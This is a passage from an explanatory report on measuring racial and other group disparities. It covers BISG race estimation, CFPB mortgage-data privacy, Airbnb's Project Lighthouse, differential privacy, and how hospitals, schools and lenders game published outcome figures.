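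The analyst can assign each person to their most likely group or use the probabilities as weights, so that a person with a 0.73 probability of being Black counts as 0.73 of a Black applicant. A newer version of the method also uses first names. The Census Bureau's April 2026 release made that easier by providing figures for 156,620 surnames and 53,616 first names, according to *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026).

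The formula assumes that among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live. This is often false, because relatives who share a name tend to live near each other. Faults in the underlying data also cause errors that affect racial groups unevenly. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) points out that the census undercounts minority groups and that its surname files omit many rarer minority names.

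*STRATA* (2025) reports that BISG misclassifies the race of 15.1% of Florida voters, whose true race is on the voter file. It often classifies minority people in affluent neighbourhoods as white, because it gives a Black resident of a mostly white area a low probability of being Black unless their surname is very distinctive, as the second person in the example shows.

### How the errors change the measured gap

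The lender from the first section approved 600 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 180 of 400 in group B. If it did not know each applicant's group and its estimates put 15% of each group in the other, the "group B" in its report would contain 340 people from group B and 150 from group A.

| Who is mislabelled | Approval rate, labelled A | Approval rate, labelled B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
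| Nobody | 60.0% | 45.0% | 0.75 |
| 15% of each group, at random | 59.0% | 49.6% | 0.84 |
| 15% of each group, depending on wealth | 64.3% | 39.8% | 0.62 |

Random errors mix the groups and shrink the measured gap, here by enough to lift the lender over the four-fifths threshold. In the last row, the lender approves 75% of the mislabelled members of group B, who live in affluent areas, and 40% of the mislabelled members of group A, who live in poorer areas. These errors move mostly approved applicants out of group B and mostly rejected applicants into it, so the gap looks wider than it is.

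Studies have found that estimating people's race can overstate or understate gaps between groups. Two studies of mortgage data that Xin and colleagues review found that BISG overstated racial gaps, while a study that judged race from images found that BISG understated gaps in loan approvals. *STRATA* cites the same study for distortions of up to 43% in small-business lending. Xin and colleagues linked North Carolina voters' self-reported race to car insurance premiums in their postcodes, and found that using estimated race instead could shrink or enlarge the measured differences in price.

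*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (2023) shows that the usual estimate of disparities without recorded race is biased unless race is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same surname, address and other recorded facts. This condition fails if a loan officer treats a Black and a white applicant differently when they have the same surname, street and finances. The method is therefore least dependable in audits of decisions that involve direct discrimination.

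These problems came up in a case the CFPB brought against Ally Bank over car loans in 2013. The agency used estimates of borrowers' race, and critics argued that such estimates could not support large penalties. Insurance regulators in Colorado and New York have since considered similar methods.

Statisticians have proposed better ways to estimate racial gaps with BISG, which infers race from surname and address. Some report the whole range of gaps consistent with the data, and one newer estimator corrects the bias in the estimated gap if surnames affect outcomes only through race and other recorded facts. A published table based on BISG should at least give the range, because a single impact ratio of 0.84 would reassure readers about a lender whose real ratio was 0.75.

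### Putting names back on mortgage records

Most mortgage applicants tell lenders their race, so the lenders' difficulty lies in publishing the data. The public mortgage file contains no names, but local property records typically show a homebuyer's name, address, lender and loan amount. If only one row in the mortgage file has the same lender, census tract and amount, that row must be the buyer's. A neighbour can then look up the buyer's income, race and age band.

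Such unique rows are common. The CFPB's *Disclosure of Loan-Level HMDA Data* (2019), which sets out the agency's privacy policy for the file, cites Federal Reserve researchers who found in 2005 that more than 90% of loan records were unique on those three facts. In a 2017 paper, the economist Anthony Yezer matched one lender's loans in one tract to public records and identified 72% of the borrowers. Rejected applicants are harder to find because a refused loan leaves no entry in the property records, though someone who knows them might still recognise the row.

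Lenders' groups told the CFPB that outsiders could identify over 80% of the loans in the older public file and "virtually 100%" with the new fields. The agency could not tell which research supported the 80% figure. The "virtually 100%" figure did not account for the changes the agency was planning to make.

### The CFPB's balancing test

The Dodd-Frank Act required the CFPB to protect applicants' privacy while still serving the mortgage law's purposes. The CFPB reads this as a balancing test. It considers a file risky only if some fields would substantially help to identify a person and others would then reveal something sensitive that is not already public. In such a file, it withholds or makes less precise any field whose public benefit does not justify the risk.

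The CFPB publishes the lender's name and the census tract, although both make applicants much easier to identify. Without the lenders' names, nobody could hold an individual lender to account. The CFPB also publishes income and the reasons for denial, which are sensitive. It entirely withholds other fields, including the street address, the credit score and the underwriting software's recommendation, as described in the section on mortgages.

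It publishes less precise values for most of the remaining risky fields. Loan amounts and property values appear as the midpoint of a $10,000 band, so a loan of $117,834 is shown as $115,000. Ages appear in ten-year bands, with an extra marker for people aged 62 or over, who can qualify for reverse mortgages. Debt-to-income ratios appear as whole percentages from 36% to just under 50%, and in bands outside that range.

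Blurring loan amounts into $10,000 bands protects people unevenly. The band is a fifth of a $50,000 loan but a hundredth of a $1 million loan, so it hides small loans better and also makes them harder to study. Other published fields can partly undo the blurring. For example, a house with a published value of $205,000 is actually worth between $200,000 and $210,000. If its only loan is 50% of that value, the loan must be between $100,000 and $105,000, a range half as wide as the published band. The CFPB acknowledges this weakness but says outsiders will not know which houses have only one loan.

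Lenders warned of identity theft, predatory marketing and fraud against older borrowers. Some wanted the CFPB to publish only totals or to withhold the new fields. Consumer and community advocates replied that individual records had been public for decades without any evidence of harm to applicants. The CFPB also knew of no harmful identification since the first release in 1991, and noted that the file has no Social Security or account numbers. These points are reassuring about large-scale fraud, but the lack of known cases is weaker evidence about snooping, because someone who looks up a neighbour's income has no reason to report it.

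The CFPB also rejected some of the advocates' proposals. They asked for a scrambled code in place of each address, so that they could spot lenders who repeatedly refinance the same house to extract fees. The agency refused because anyone who identified one loan on a house could have used the code to find all the others. The advocates also proposed replacing credit scores with percentile ranges. The agency rejected this too, saying that a percentile would reveal about as much as the score. One industry commenter had also wanted the scores published because they matter so much to fair-lending analysis.

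Privacy specialists often recommend a stricter approach than the CFPB's, treating every field other than the sensitive one as a possible clue to identity. Few of the public mortgage fields could be released under that standard. The CFPB's approach is easier to defend for a law whose stated purpose is disclosure, but omitting the credit score was a serious loss because it accounts for a large part of the racial gap in denials. For anyone studying automated decisions, the missing software recommendation is probably a greater loss.

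### Hidden cells and simple subtraction

Publishing tables instead of individual records removes much of the risk but not all, as the first section's example of four applicants in a small town showed. The usual response is suppression, or leaving a cell blank if it covers too few people.

Suppose a lender reports 100 denials in total, 60 in group A and 35 in group B, and leaves group C blank. The published cells add up to 95, so the blank must be 5. To prevent this, the lender has to blank out a second cell. If it hides group B too, readers learn only that B and C had 40 denials between them, but the lender has withheld a figure that was safe to publish on its own. Readers could still work out group C's figure if another table gave group B's denials by sex or county.

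### Airbnb's Project Lighthouse

Black travellers had complained that Airbnb hosts turned them away, but the company had no record of guests' race. *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) describes Project Lighthouse, the system Airbnb built in response. The system measures perceived race, because a host who discriminates is reacting to a guest's photo and first name, not to the race the guest would report on a form.

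Airbnb considered BISG, but its preliminary research suggested that the method was too inaccurate for the purpose. Instead, an outside research partner receives guests' photos and first names, and its staff record the race they perceive. Airbnb encrypts the file of photos and names so that only the partner can open it. The file labels each guest with a random number instead of an account name, and Airbnb destroys the list that connects the two.

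Random numbers alone would not keep guests anonymous, because Airbnb's staff could recognise them from their booking histories. Airbnb therefore applies k-anonymity, which requires each combination of potentially identifying facts in the data to appear in at least k rows. Basu and colleagues illustrate this with five guests and k = 2.

| Guest | Accepted | Rejected | What Airbnb keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
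| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 accepted, 1.5 rejected |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 accepted, 1.5 rejected |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 accepted, 1 rejected |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 accepted, 1 rejected |
| 5 | 11 | 1 | Nothing |

Guests 1 and 2 have slightly different histories, so the system gives both the average of the two. Guests 3 and 4 already have matching histories. Guest 5's history resembles no one else's, so the system leaves it out.

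If the partner perceived both guest 1 and guest 2 as white, anyone who knows guest 1's history can still infer how the partner classified guest 1 without knowing which row is which. The small-town table had the same flaw because all four applicants shared one outcome. To prevent this, Airbnb changes a label at random whenever everyone in a matching set has the same one. The system automatically deletes the combined data after 30 days.

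These protections reduce accuracy. Basu and colleagues simulated experiments with between 150,000 and 600,000 booking requests to find the smallest change in the racial gap that Airbnb could reliably detect. That threshold rose by up to a quarter of a percentage point with k at 5 or 10, and by a quarter to half a point with k at 100. A larger sample could make up the difference, which is feasible for a company with millions of bookings but not for a small lender.

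Airbnb published its first results in 2022, based on a random sample of 750,000 requests made in 2021. Its *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024) added figures for 2023.

| Perceived race of guest | Requests that led to a booking, 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 93.4% | 95.7% |
| Black | 91.4% | 94.8% |
| Latino/Hispanic | 93.4% | 95.8% |
| White | 94.1% | 96.2% |
| Other or unknown | 93.2% | 95.8% |

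The gap between Black and white guests' booking failure rates fell from 2.7 percentage points in 2021 to 1.4 in 2023, which the company describes as "nearly cut in half". The relative gap shrank less, with Black guests' requests failing 1.46 times as often as white guests' in 2021 (8.6% against 5.9%) and 1.37 times as often in 2023 (5.2% against 3.8%). Most of the improvement came from fewer failures for everyone.

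The figures also combine bookings that hosts review with bookings they don't. Most reservations go through Instant Book, where the host does not review the guest. If 60% of each group's requests went through Instant Book and all succeeded, the whole 2021 gap would come from the other 40%, where it would be almost 7 points. Airbnb does not publish separate rates, so readers cannot tell how differently hosts treat guests when they have a choice.

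Airbnb has nevertheless learned something from Lighthouse about which remedies work. Hiding guests' photos until the host accepted the booking closed only about a fifth of the gap at the time. The company then let more people use Instant Book and prompted hosts to answer requests they would otherwise have ignored. Airbnb credits these and other changes for the later improvement. This is plausible, but the company has not published a comparison that would separate their effects.

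Airbnb's 2022 announcement put the 2021 success rate for Latino guests at 94.4%, while its 2024 report put it at 93.4%. Outsiders cannot check which figure is correct because they don't have the application-level data. The lower one is probably right, because Airbnb said the widest gap was between Black and white guests, and 94.4% would have put Latino guests above white ones. Airbnb's page on the project was still headed "2024 update" in September 2026.

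### Adding noise

Differential privacy protects people by adding random noise to the published numbers. Let M be the procedure that produces a table, and let D and D′ be two sets of records that differ in one person. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S)

With differential privacy at ε = 0.5, one person's record can make any result at most 1.65 times as likely, so a reader learns little about any individual, even with outside information. Airbnb chose not to build on this method because it had a narrower aim, which was mainly to stop people from learning a guest's perceived race with certainty.

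One person changes a simple count, such as the number of approvals, by at most 1. The publisher can meet the standard by adding noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric and peaks at zero. The noise has a standard deviation of √2 / ε, which is about 2.8 when ε is 0.5.

The same 2.8 approvals matter far more in a small group. If the group's size is public, the noise typically moves the approval rate by

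2.8 / 12 = 24 percentage points in a group of 12

2.8 / 1,200 = 0.24 percentage points in a group of 1,200

Approval rates also vary by chance. If the underlying rate is 50%, chance typically moves the observed rate by 14 percentage points in a group of 12 people and by 1.4 points in a group of 1,200. The noise added for privacy is larger than this variation for 12 people, equal to it for 32, and trivial for 1,200.

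Adding noise prevents readers from working out a hidden count by subtraction. If the lender that hid a count of 5 had added noise separately to its total and its two published cells, the result would have a standard deviation of 4.9, and a reader could not tell 5 from 0 or 10.

The protection weakens, however, with each additional table about the same people, because the values of ε add up. A publisher that wants ten tables and a combined ε of 0.5 can give each table only 0.05. The noise on each count then has a standard deviation of 28, equal to 2.4 percentage points even for the group of 1,200. Detailed breakdowns by race, sex, age and place quickly use up the combined ε.

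### Who disappears from the figures

All of these methods make it hardest for the public to see how small groups are treated. If a branch approves 720 of its 1,200 group A applicants and 3 of its 12 group B applicants, suppression leaves group B's result blank, and noise could easily change its approval rate from 25% to 5% or 45%. Group A's 60% approval rate stays accurate under either method.

Exact figures would most easily expose people in the smallest groups, because there are so few of them. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from surname and address, counts many minority residents of affluent white areas as white, so they are missing from their own groups' figures. Airbnb's tables have no separate line for Native American guests.

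The branch could combine five years of data. With 60 group B applicants, the noise would move the approval rate by about 5 points, so a 35-point gap would still be visible. But if the branch had installed new software in the fifth year, the combined figure would mostly reflect the old system. Combining several branches would have the same drawback as pooled hiring audits.

### Letting some people see the exact records

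Some arrangements keep exact records for small groups but limit who can use them. They differ in how much anyone outside the organisation can check.

| Arrangement | Who sees exact records | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Public rows with blurred fields | The regulator | Any comparison that the remaining fields allow |
| Confidential filing | The regulator | Only what the regulator chooses to publish |
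| Secure research access | Approved researchers as well | Approved researchers can test their own questions; others read the results |
| Computation on encrypted data | Only whoever already held them | The results of calculations agreed in advance |

Confidential filing with a regulator is the simplest way to protect privacy, and one lender argued that it would be enough for mortgages. The CFPB disagreed because Congress wrote the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act to inform the public as well as officials. Under confidential filing, if the regulator stops looking for discrimination, nobody else can use the data to continue the work.

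Secure access lets researchers analyse the real records in a controlled setting, where staff check the results before releasing them. Federal Reserve economists had comparable access to the confidential mortgage file, which let them show what credit scores explained. Another approved team can repeat such work, but a journalist or tenants' group usually can't. Whoever grants access can also refuse it.

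Encrypted computation is useful when different bodies hold the decisions and the group data. In one common technique, a lender with 9 denials splits that number into two random-looking pieces, such as 5,214 and −5,205, and sends one to each of two servers. Each server adds up the pieces from all the lenders. Adding the two servers' sums gives the total number of denials, but neither sum is meaningful alone.

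Outsiders might be able to confirm that the servers added correctly, but not that the lender really had 9 denials. Encryption also does not correct bad inputs. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024), which builds on BISG, notes that gap estimates based on BISG can still be biased. In Europe, the technique might help organisations comply with Article 4a's ban on sharing, though the article does not specify whether encrypted pieces count as shared data.

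Mortgage reporting would probably improve most if the CFPB published more of what it can already calculate. Community advocates asked it for average credit scores by lender and tract, and it said only that it would consider releasing more information. It could also publish each large lender's denial gap after controlling for credit scores, without revealing anyone's score. A lender with a dozen minority applicants would still have too few for a meaningful figure, so an examiner would have to read those twelve files.

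## How reported figures are gamed

An organisation with bad published figures can improve its decisions or find another way to make the figures look better. The fourth premise in the case for publication is that organisations improve their decisions. American hospitals and schools offer the best test of this premise, because researchers have followed both for decades and could often check the published figures against other records.

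### New York's death rates for bypass surgery

In 1990 the New York State Department of Health published each hospital's 1989 death rate for bypass surgery, which routes blood around blocked arteries in the heart. The newspaper *Newsday* sued the department to get the figures for individual surgeons (Chassin, Hannan and DeBuono, 1996, *M.D.'s Describe Concerns About Public Release of Outcome Statistics*). New York began publishing surgeons' rates in 1992, and Pennsylvania published rates for hospitals and surgeons that November.

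A hospital that takes sicker patients will have more deaths even if its surgeons are excellent, so the state adjusts for risk. Analysts fit a statistical model to the records of bypass patients across the state. It estimates each patient's probability of dying from facts recorded before the operation, such as age, heart function and other illnesses:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a risk factor, and each b is the weight that the model gives it. Adding up p for all of a hospital's patients gives its expected deaths, the number who would have died if the hospital had matched the state's average performance with the same patients. The risk-adjusted death rate is then

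(observed deaths / expected deaths) × statewide death rate

New York's statewide death rate in 2016 was 1.67%, according to Long Island Press' *Northwell Health Cardiac Surgery Programs Among New York's Best* (2019). Suppose that 10 of a hospital's 400 patients died that year and the model predicted 8 deaths. The hospital's raw death rate is 2.5%, but its adjusted rate is 10/8 × 1.67% = 2.09%. At another hospital, 7 of 400 patients died, but the patients were healthier and the model predicted 5 deaths. Its adjusted rate is 7/5 × 1.67% = 2.34%, so it ranks below the first hospital despite having fewer deaths.

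With so few deaths, neither hospital differs from the state average by more than chance could explain. In the real 2016 figures, only Lenox Hill Hospital in Manhattan did significantly better than average, and it had no deaths.

The formula is most vulnerable to gaming in its expected deaths, because these are calculated from records that hospitals supply. If the hospital with 10 deaths recorded more of its patients' illnesses, and the model then expected 10 deaths instead of 8, the hospital's adjusted rate would fall from 2.09% to 1.67% even though the same number of patients had died. *Public reporting of hospital outcomes based on administrative data*, an article about hospital reports in Queensland, makes a similar distinction between deaths, which hospitals record reliably, and diagnosis codes, which vary in accuracy.

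### Whether surgery became safer

Edward Hannan and colleagues, who analysed the data for the state, studied all 57,187 people who had a bypass and no other heart surgery in New York from 1989 to 1992. The raw death rate fell 21%, from 3.52% to 2.78%, and the risk-adjusted rate fell 41%, from 4.17% to 2.45%. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) reports that hospitals and surgeons with good, middling and poor records all improved.

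The adjusted rate can fall twice as fast as the raw rate only if expected deaths per patient rise, and these figures imply that they rose by about a third in three years. Either surgeons were operating on much sicker people, or hospitals were recording more illness in the same kinds of people.

Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld argued in 1995 that much of the change came from how patients' conditions were recorded. After publication began, the share of patients recorded with chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% to 17.4%, and the share recorded with congestive heart failure from 1.7% to 7.6%. They estimated that the extra recording accounted for about two-fifths of the fall in the adjusted death rate.

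Some of the extra recording was probably honest. Hospitals had little reason to record lung disease carefully before the state used it to judge them, so the early files may have missed real cases. But honest corrections also distort the trend, because they make the 1992 patients look sicker than the 1989 patients.

But better recording cannot explain the 21% fall in the raw death rate. Mark Chassin, a physician who was the state's health commissioner for part of this period, argues that the figures led many hospitals to improve their heart surgery programmes. At one hospital, 11 of 42 emergency bypass patients died in 1992. Staff found they were operating before patients were stable and using balloon pumps, which support a failing heart, less often than other hospitals. They changed both practices, and in 1993 none of 54 emergency patients died, according to *Managed competition*. This is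 unlikely to have been luck, because even if each patient's risk of dying had been only 10%, the chance of all 54 surviving would have been about 0.3%.

Publication may also have driven out some weak surgeons. MDedge reports a study of New York's data from 1989 to 2002 in which 20% of the surgeons in the bottom quarter stopped practising, compared with 5% of the others. *The Role of Information in Medical Markets* (Cutler, Huckman and Landrum, 2004) found that hospitals with poor ratings later reduced their adjusted death rates. But a hospital's worst year is partly bad luck, so some of these hospitals would have improved anyway.

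It is harder to show that publication caused the statewide fall, because bypass surgery was becoming safer elsewhere too. A Duke University study of Medicare patients aged 65 or over found that the death rate fell by 33% in New York and 19% nationally, according to *Publishing CABG results may mean better outcomes*. By 1992 New York had the lowest risk-adjusted death rate of any state, California Healthline's *Cardiac Care* reports. But surgeons in Maine, New Hampshire and Vermont cut deaths by about a quarter without publishing their results. They compared them privately and visited one another's hospitals.

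*Cardiac surgery report cards*, a review in *The Annals of Thoracic Surgery*, concludes that hospitals' internal quality programmes, rather than public disclosure, may deserve the credit. The two are hard to separate in New York, where, by Chassin's account, the published figures led many hospitals to start such programmes. Chassin also said that the hospital with the emergency deaths would have changed less if it had received the data without help analysing it.

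### The patients surgeons turned away

A surgeon can also lower a death rate by declining to operate on people who are likely to die. Risk adjustment is supposed to remove this incentive, but surgeons can see risks that the model leaves out, such as a patient's frailty. If the model puts a patient's risk of dying at 4% and the surgeon can tell that the real risk is 12%, operating adds an average of 0.12 deaths to the surgeon's actual count but only 0.04 to the model's expected count.

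Some models are also least accurate for the highest-risk patients. *A contemporary risk model for predicting 30-day mortality following percutaneous coronary intervention* notes that EuroSCORE II, a model used in British heart surgery, predicted deaths poorly in emergency operations. If a model understates the risk of certain cases, doctors who take them will look worse than they are.

Doctors say they respond to this incentive. In one survey, 63% of heart surgeons reported accepting only healthier bypass candidates because of report cards, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients. In another survey, 66% of New York heart surgeons said they would be less likely to perform a high-risk bypass than to repair a torn aorta in an equally risky patient. The state published death rates for bypasses but not for aortic repairs. Surgeons who dislike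 report cards have a reason to exaggerate the harm, so these answers need support from patients' records.

A lower death rate among surgical patients does not necessarily mean that fewer people died, because surgeons choose whom to operate on. Suppose 1,000 people need a bypass. Of these, 800 have a 2% risk of dying if they have the operation. The other 200 are frail, and their risk of dying is 10% with surgery and 20% without it. If surgeons operate on everybody, 16 + 20 = 36 people die, and the published rate is 3.6%. If they turn the frail patients away, the published rate falls to 2%, but 16 + 40 = 56 people die. Risk adjustment corrects the published rate only if the records show who was frail.

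Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, avoided this problem by following nearly 1.8 million elderly Medicare patients who had heart attacks between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery. A heart attack is an emergency that puts most survivors in hospital, so report cards should not affect who is in the group. The researchers compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states over the same years (difference-in-differences).

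In one study, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became about 4% to 5% healthier relative to bypass patients elsewhere, as measured by their hospital spending and days in hospital during the previous year. Heart-attack patients did not become healthier, so surgeons were choosing healthier patients for bypass surgery.

The report cards also increased the number of operations. The share of heart-attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 13.1%, and all of the increase was among healthier people. Sicker patients, defined as those who had been in hospital in the year before their heart attack, had no more bypasses than before. They had fewer angioplasties, in which doctors widen a blocked artery from the inside. Their rate of returning to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%.

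The evidence on deaths was weaker. Deaths within a year rose by an estimated 0.45 percentage points across all heart-attack patients, from a base of 33%, but the increase was of borderline statistical significance. One benefit was that more of the severely ill went to teaching hospitals, which may have been better equipped to treat them. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had harmed patients overall, at least in the short run.

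Only two states had these report cards, so any other change in heart care there could be mistaken for an effect of the report cards. To reduce this risk, the researchers repeated the analysis using only three nearby states for comparison. The increase in heart failure among sicker patients remained, but the increase in hospital spending was no longer statistically significant. The data end in 1994, too early to show whether hospitals' improvements eventually outweighed the harm.

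Other studies disagree on whether surgeons avoided sick patients. The Duke researchers found no sign that high-risk New Yorkers had lost access to surgery or had to leave the state for it, though their data ended in 1992. But at one large heart centre in Ohio, patients from New York began arriving sicker than patients from elsewhere after 1989. Their death rate was 5.2%, compared with 2.9% for Ohio residents, a difference that had not existed in the 1980s. Both findings could be true if only a few very sick people travelled.

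New York also publishes death rates for angioplasty, and a comparison with Michigan, which did not, suggests that New York doctors were selective about which patients they treated. According to Relias Media's *Study raises concerns on public reporting of data*, Michigan's patients were twice as likely to die in hospital, but the difference disappeared once researchers allowed for how much sicker they were.

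In 2005, Rachel Werner, David Asch and Daniel Polsky examined how this selection affected racial groups. They compared bypass rates among more than 300,000 heart-attack patients in New York with rates in other states, before and after New York first published its figures. White patients were already more likely than Black and Hispanic patients to have a bypass. The gap widened in New York after publication but did not change significantly in the comparison states. Gaps in angioplasty did not widen in the same way, which suggests that the bypass reports were responsible, rather than a general decline in the care of minority patients.

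Werner and colleagues suggested that surgeons may have treated race as a sign of risks that the model missed. The gap returned to roughly its earlier size over the following years. New York's report cards gave no figures by race, so their readers could not have seen the gap widen. Even death rates by race would not have shown it, because the patients affected never had the operation. Readers would have needed to know what share of each group's heart-attack patients had surgery.

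### Leaving the sickest patients out

Since 2006 New York has excluded patients in cardiogenic shock from its published death rates. In this condition the heart suddenly cannot pump enough blood, and many patients die whatever their doctors do. Because their deaths are not counted, doctors have less reason to refuse to treat them.

Leivaditis and colleagues report that the exclusion was associated with less avoidance of risk, though some high-risk patients may still go untreated. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory* found that shock patients in states with public reporting were less likely to receive mechanical support for their circulation and more likely to die in hospital. Among those whose shock followed a heart attack, however, death rates did not differ significantly, so it is unclear how much harm the lower use of these devices did.

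Excluding a group from the figures hides from the public how hospitals treat some of their most vulnerable patients. It also gives hospitals a reason to describe a borderline patient as being in shock, because a diagnosis they make themselves then removes a hopeless case from the figures.

Recent reviews of report cards reach different verdicts. Kelham, Wragg and Jones (2019), in *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes*, describe the evidence on clinical outcomes as mostly positive, but caution that the studies differ too much for a firm conclusion. Leivaditis and colleagues find modest improvements in some outcomes and call risk aversion the most consistently documented side effect, though their narrative review has no formal method for weighing studies by quality.

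Results outside New York are also mixed. In California, the odds of dying after a bypass fell by 24% between 2003 and 2006 under a new reporting law, according to Cardiovascular Business' *ATS*, but there was no comparison with other states. *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance* cites a study of Cleveland, where hospitals had report cards in the 1990s. The death rate there fell by 0.21 percentage points every six months, barely different from 0.18 in the rest of Ohio.

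### School results by subgroup

American schools have had to report results by subgroup for more than twenty years. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, signed in 2002, states tested pupils in reading and maths every year from third to eighth grade and once in high school, and published the results by race, family income, disability and English proficiency. Each group had to meet the state's target, so a school with a high average could fail because its disabled pupils fell short. A 2015 law kept the subgroup reporting but let the states decide most of the consequences.

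Each state set the minimum number of pupils a group needed to be counted separately. If the minimum was 30, a school with 29 Black pupils had no separate target for them. In 2006 the Associated Press calculated that schools were leaving about 1.9 million pupils' scores out of the racial categories for this reason. Minority pupils were about seven times as likely as white pupils to be left out. Their scores still counted towards the school's overall result, but low scores in a small group make little difference to that result.

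A minimum group size protects pupils' privacy and prevents a school from being rated as failing because two children happened to score badly. But a state can also raise the minimum to reduce its number of failing schools without improving teaching. Reporting by school district would include many of the pupils left out of school-level figures. If twenty schools in a district each have 25 Black pupils, none of the schools reports on them under a minimum of 30, but the district can report on all 500.

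Schools could also change whose scores counted. In Florida in the 1990s, the scores of pupils classified as disabled did not count towards a school's rating. David Figlio and Lawrence Getzler found that schools there became more likely to classify low-income and low-scoring pupils as disabled after the state introduced a new test. Julie Cullen and Randall Reback found a moderate amount of similar behaviour in Texas, which was already rating schools on the results of racial and income groups. Schools there exempted more of a group's pupils from testing when doing so could improve the school's rating.

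In later work, Figlio found that Florida schools gave low-scoring pupils longer suspensions than high-scoring pupils for similar offences, and that the gap grew around test time. No Child Left Behind made some of these tactics harder by requiring schools to test 95% of each group and to count most disabled pupils.

Some group labels also depend on performance. Pupils who learn English well are no longer classed as English learners, so the group keeps losing its best performers and can seem to make no progress even in a school that teaches English successfully. Federal rules later let states keep counting these pupils in the group for up to two years. The same problem would affect any AI report that grouped people by a label the organisation assigns, such as "high risk" or "vulnerable customer".

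Some pupils did learn more despite the gaming. Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob compared states that already had school accountability systems with states that got one only because of the federal law. They used scores from a national test that schools had little reason to manipulate, because it had no consequences for individual schools. By 2007 the law had raised fourth-grade maths scores by 0.23 standard deviations, a substantial effect for a national policy, but it had not raised reading scores. Eighth-grade maths scores also improved, particularly among traditionally low-scoring groups.

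The law changed many things at once, so reporting by subgroup may not have caused these gains. Douglas Lauen and Michael Gaddis studied the subgroup targets specifically, using pupils' records from North Carolina, and found gains for minority and disadvantaged pupils, mainly in the lowest-scoring schools. Eric Hanushek and Margaret Raymond studied earlier state systems and found that accountability raised scores overall and narrowed the gap between Hispanic and white pupils, but not the gap between Black and white pupils.

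The targets also affected which pupils teachers helped. A school met its target by getting enough pupils over a pass mark, so it gained most from helping pupils just below the mark. Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach found that under such rules in Chicago, pupils with scores near the middle improved, while the lowest scorers gained little or nothing. A selection rate is similar because it measures only the share of people who cross a line, not how far the others are from it.

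### Four ways to change a ratio

Hospitals and schools changed their figures in four ways. They changed who was counted, as when schools suspended weak pupils at test time. They changed how cases were classified, as when hospitals recorded more lung disease. They or their states changed which figure was used, for example by raising the minimum group size. And they changed their decisions in ways that helped the figure more than the people, as when surgeons turned down frail patients. The social scientist Donald Campbell wrote in the 1970s that the more an indicator matters, the more people will distort it and the activity it is meant to measure. This is often called Campbell's law.

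The lender in the running example could use any of these methods to raise its impact ratio from 0.75 to 1.00.

| What the lender does | Group A approvals in the report | Group B approvals in the report | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600 of 1,000 | 180 of 400 | 0.75 |
| Discourages 100 group B applicants whom it would have rejected | 600 of 1,000 | 180 of 300 | 1.00 |
| Records 100 rejected group B applicants as "group unknown" | 600 of 1,000 | 180 of 300 | 1.00 |
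| Reports only on applicants with a strong credit history | 560 of 800 | 140 of 200 | 1.00 |
| Approves 150 fewer people in group A | 450 of 1,000 | 180 of 400 | 1.00 |
| Approves 60 more people in group B | 600 of 1,000 | 240 of 400 | 1.00 |

The last row is the only one in which anyone gains a loan. That is an improvement only if the 60 new borrowers can repay, since a lender in a hurry might approve people who will default and lose their homes.

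The ratio alone does not distinguish these lenders, but the counts provide some clues. If the lender discourages people from applying, group B's applications fall from 400 to 300. If it cuts approvals in group A, total approvals fall from 780 to 630. If it hides rejected applicants in the unknown category, that category will contain 100 people and no approvals, which is one more reason to publish the approval rate of applicants whose group is unknown.

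In 2023 the CFPB ordered Bank of America to pay $12 million because hundreds of its loan officers had not asked mortgage applicants about their race, ethnicity and sex, and had then falsely recorded that the applicants declined to answer. The case concerned false reporting, not discrimination in lending, but nobody could have used the bank's data to measure how it treated those applicants by race, ethnicity or sex.

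The figure for applicants with a strong credit history is accurate, but publishing it is fair only if the lender's definition of a strong history predicts repayment well. Readers therefore need to know how the lender defined the category and whether it chose the definition before or after seeing the results.

A lender can also report only its most favorable period. If it receives about 83 applications a month from group A and 33 from group B, chance alone typically moves the monthly impact ratio by about 0.16. Over twelve months, the best month would usually show a ratio close to 1.0, even though the lender's treatment of each group did not change during the year.

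Cutting approvals in group A is the hardest case to judge. The lender has reported accurately and equalised its approval rates, but 150 people have lost loans and nobody in group B has gained one. Employers that have to publish pay gaps seem to have done something similar, narrowing them partly by slowing men's pay rises. Most people who want subgroup figures published presumably want group B to be treated better, so they would not count such a change as a success, though anyone who cares only about the gap would.

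### Selective testing of automated systems

There are few documented cases of organisations deliberately gaming published outcome figures for automated decisions, partly because few such figures exist. New York City's hiring audits are the main exception in AI-specific regulation, and some of those used randomly generated test data that could not have revealed bias. Gerchick and colleagues also found that some of the 2024 audits appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 audits they replaced. They cite interviews in which auditors worried that the law's vague wording would let employers pick favourable results. This evidence does not prove that anyone intended to deceive, but it shows that the rules leave considerable room for gaming.

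Most of the other evidence comes from experiments that show what an organisation could do. *D-Hacking* (Black, Gillis and Hall, 2024) uses the term "discrimination hacking" for choosing a model because it looks fair on a particular sample, when it would not look fair on others. The name comes from p-hacking, in which scientists try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Discrimination hacking can happen by accident, since a developer who tries many models and keeps the fairest-looking one will tend to pick one that looks fair partly by chance.

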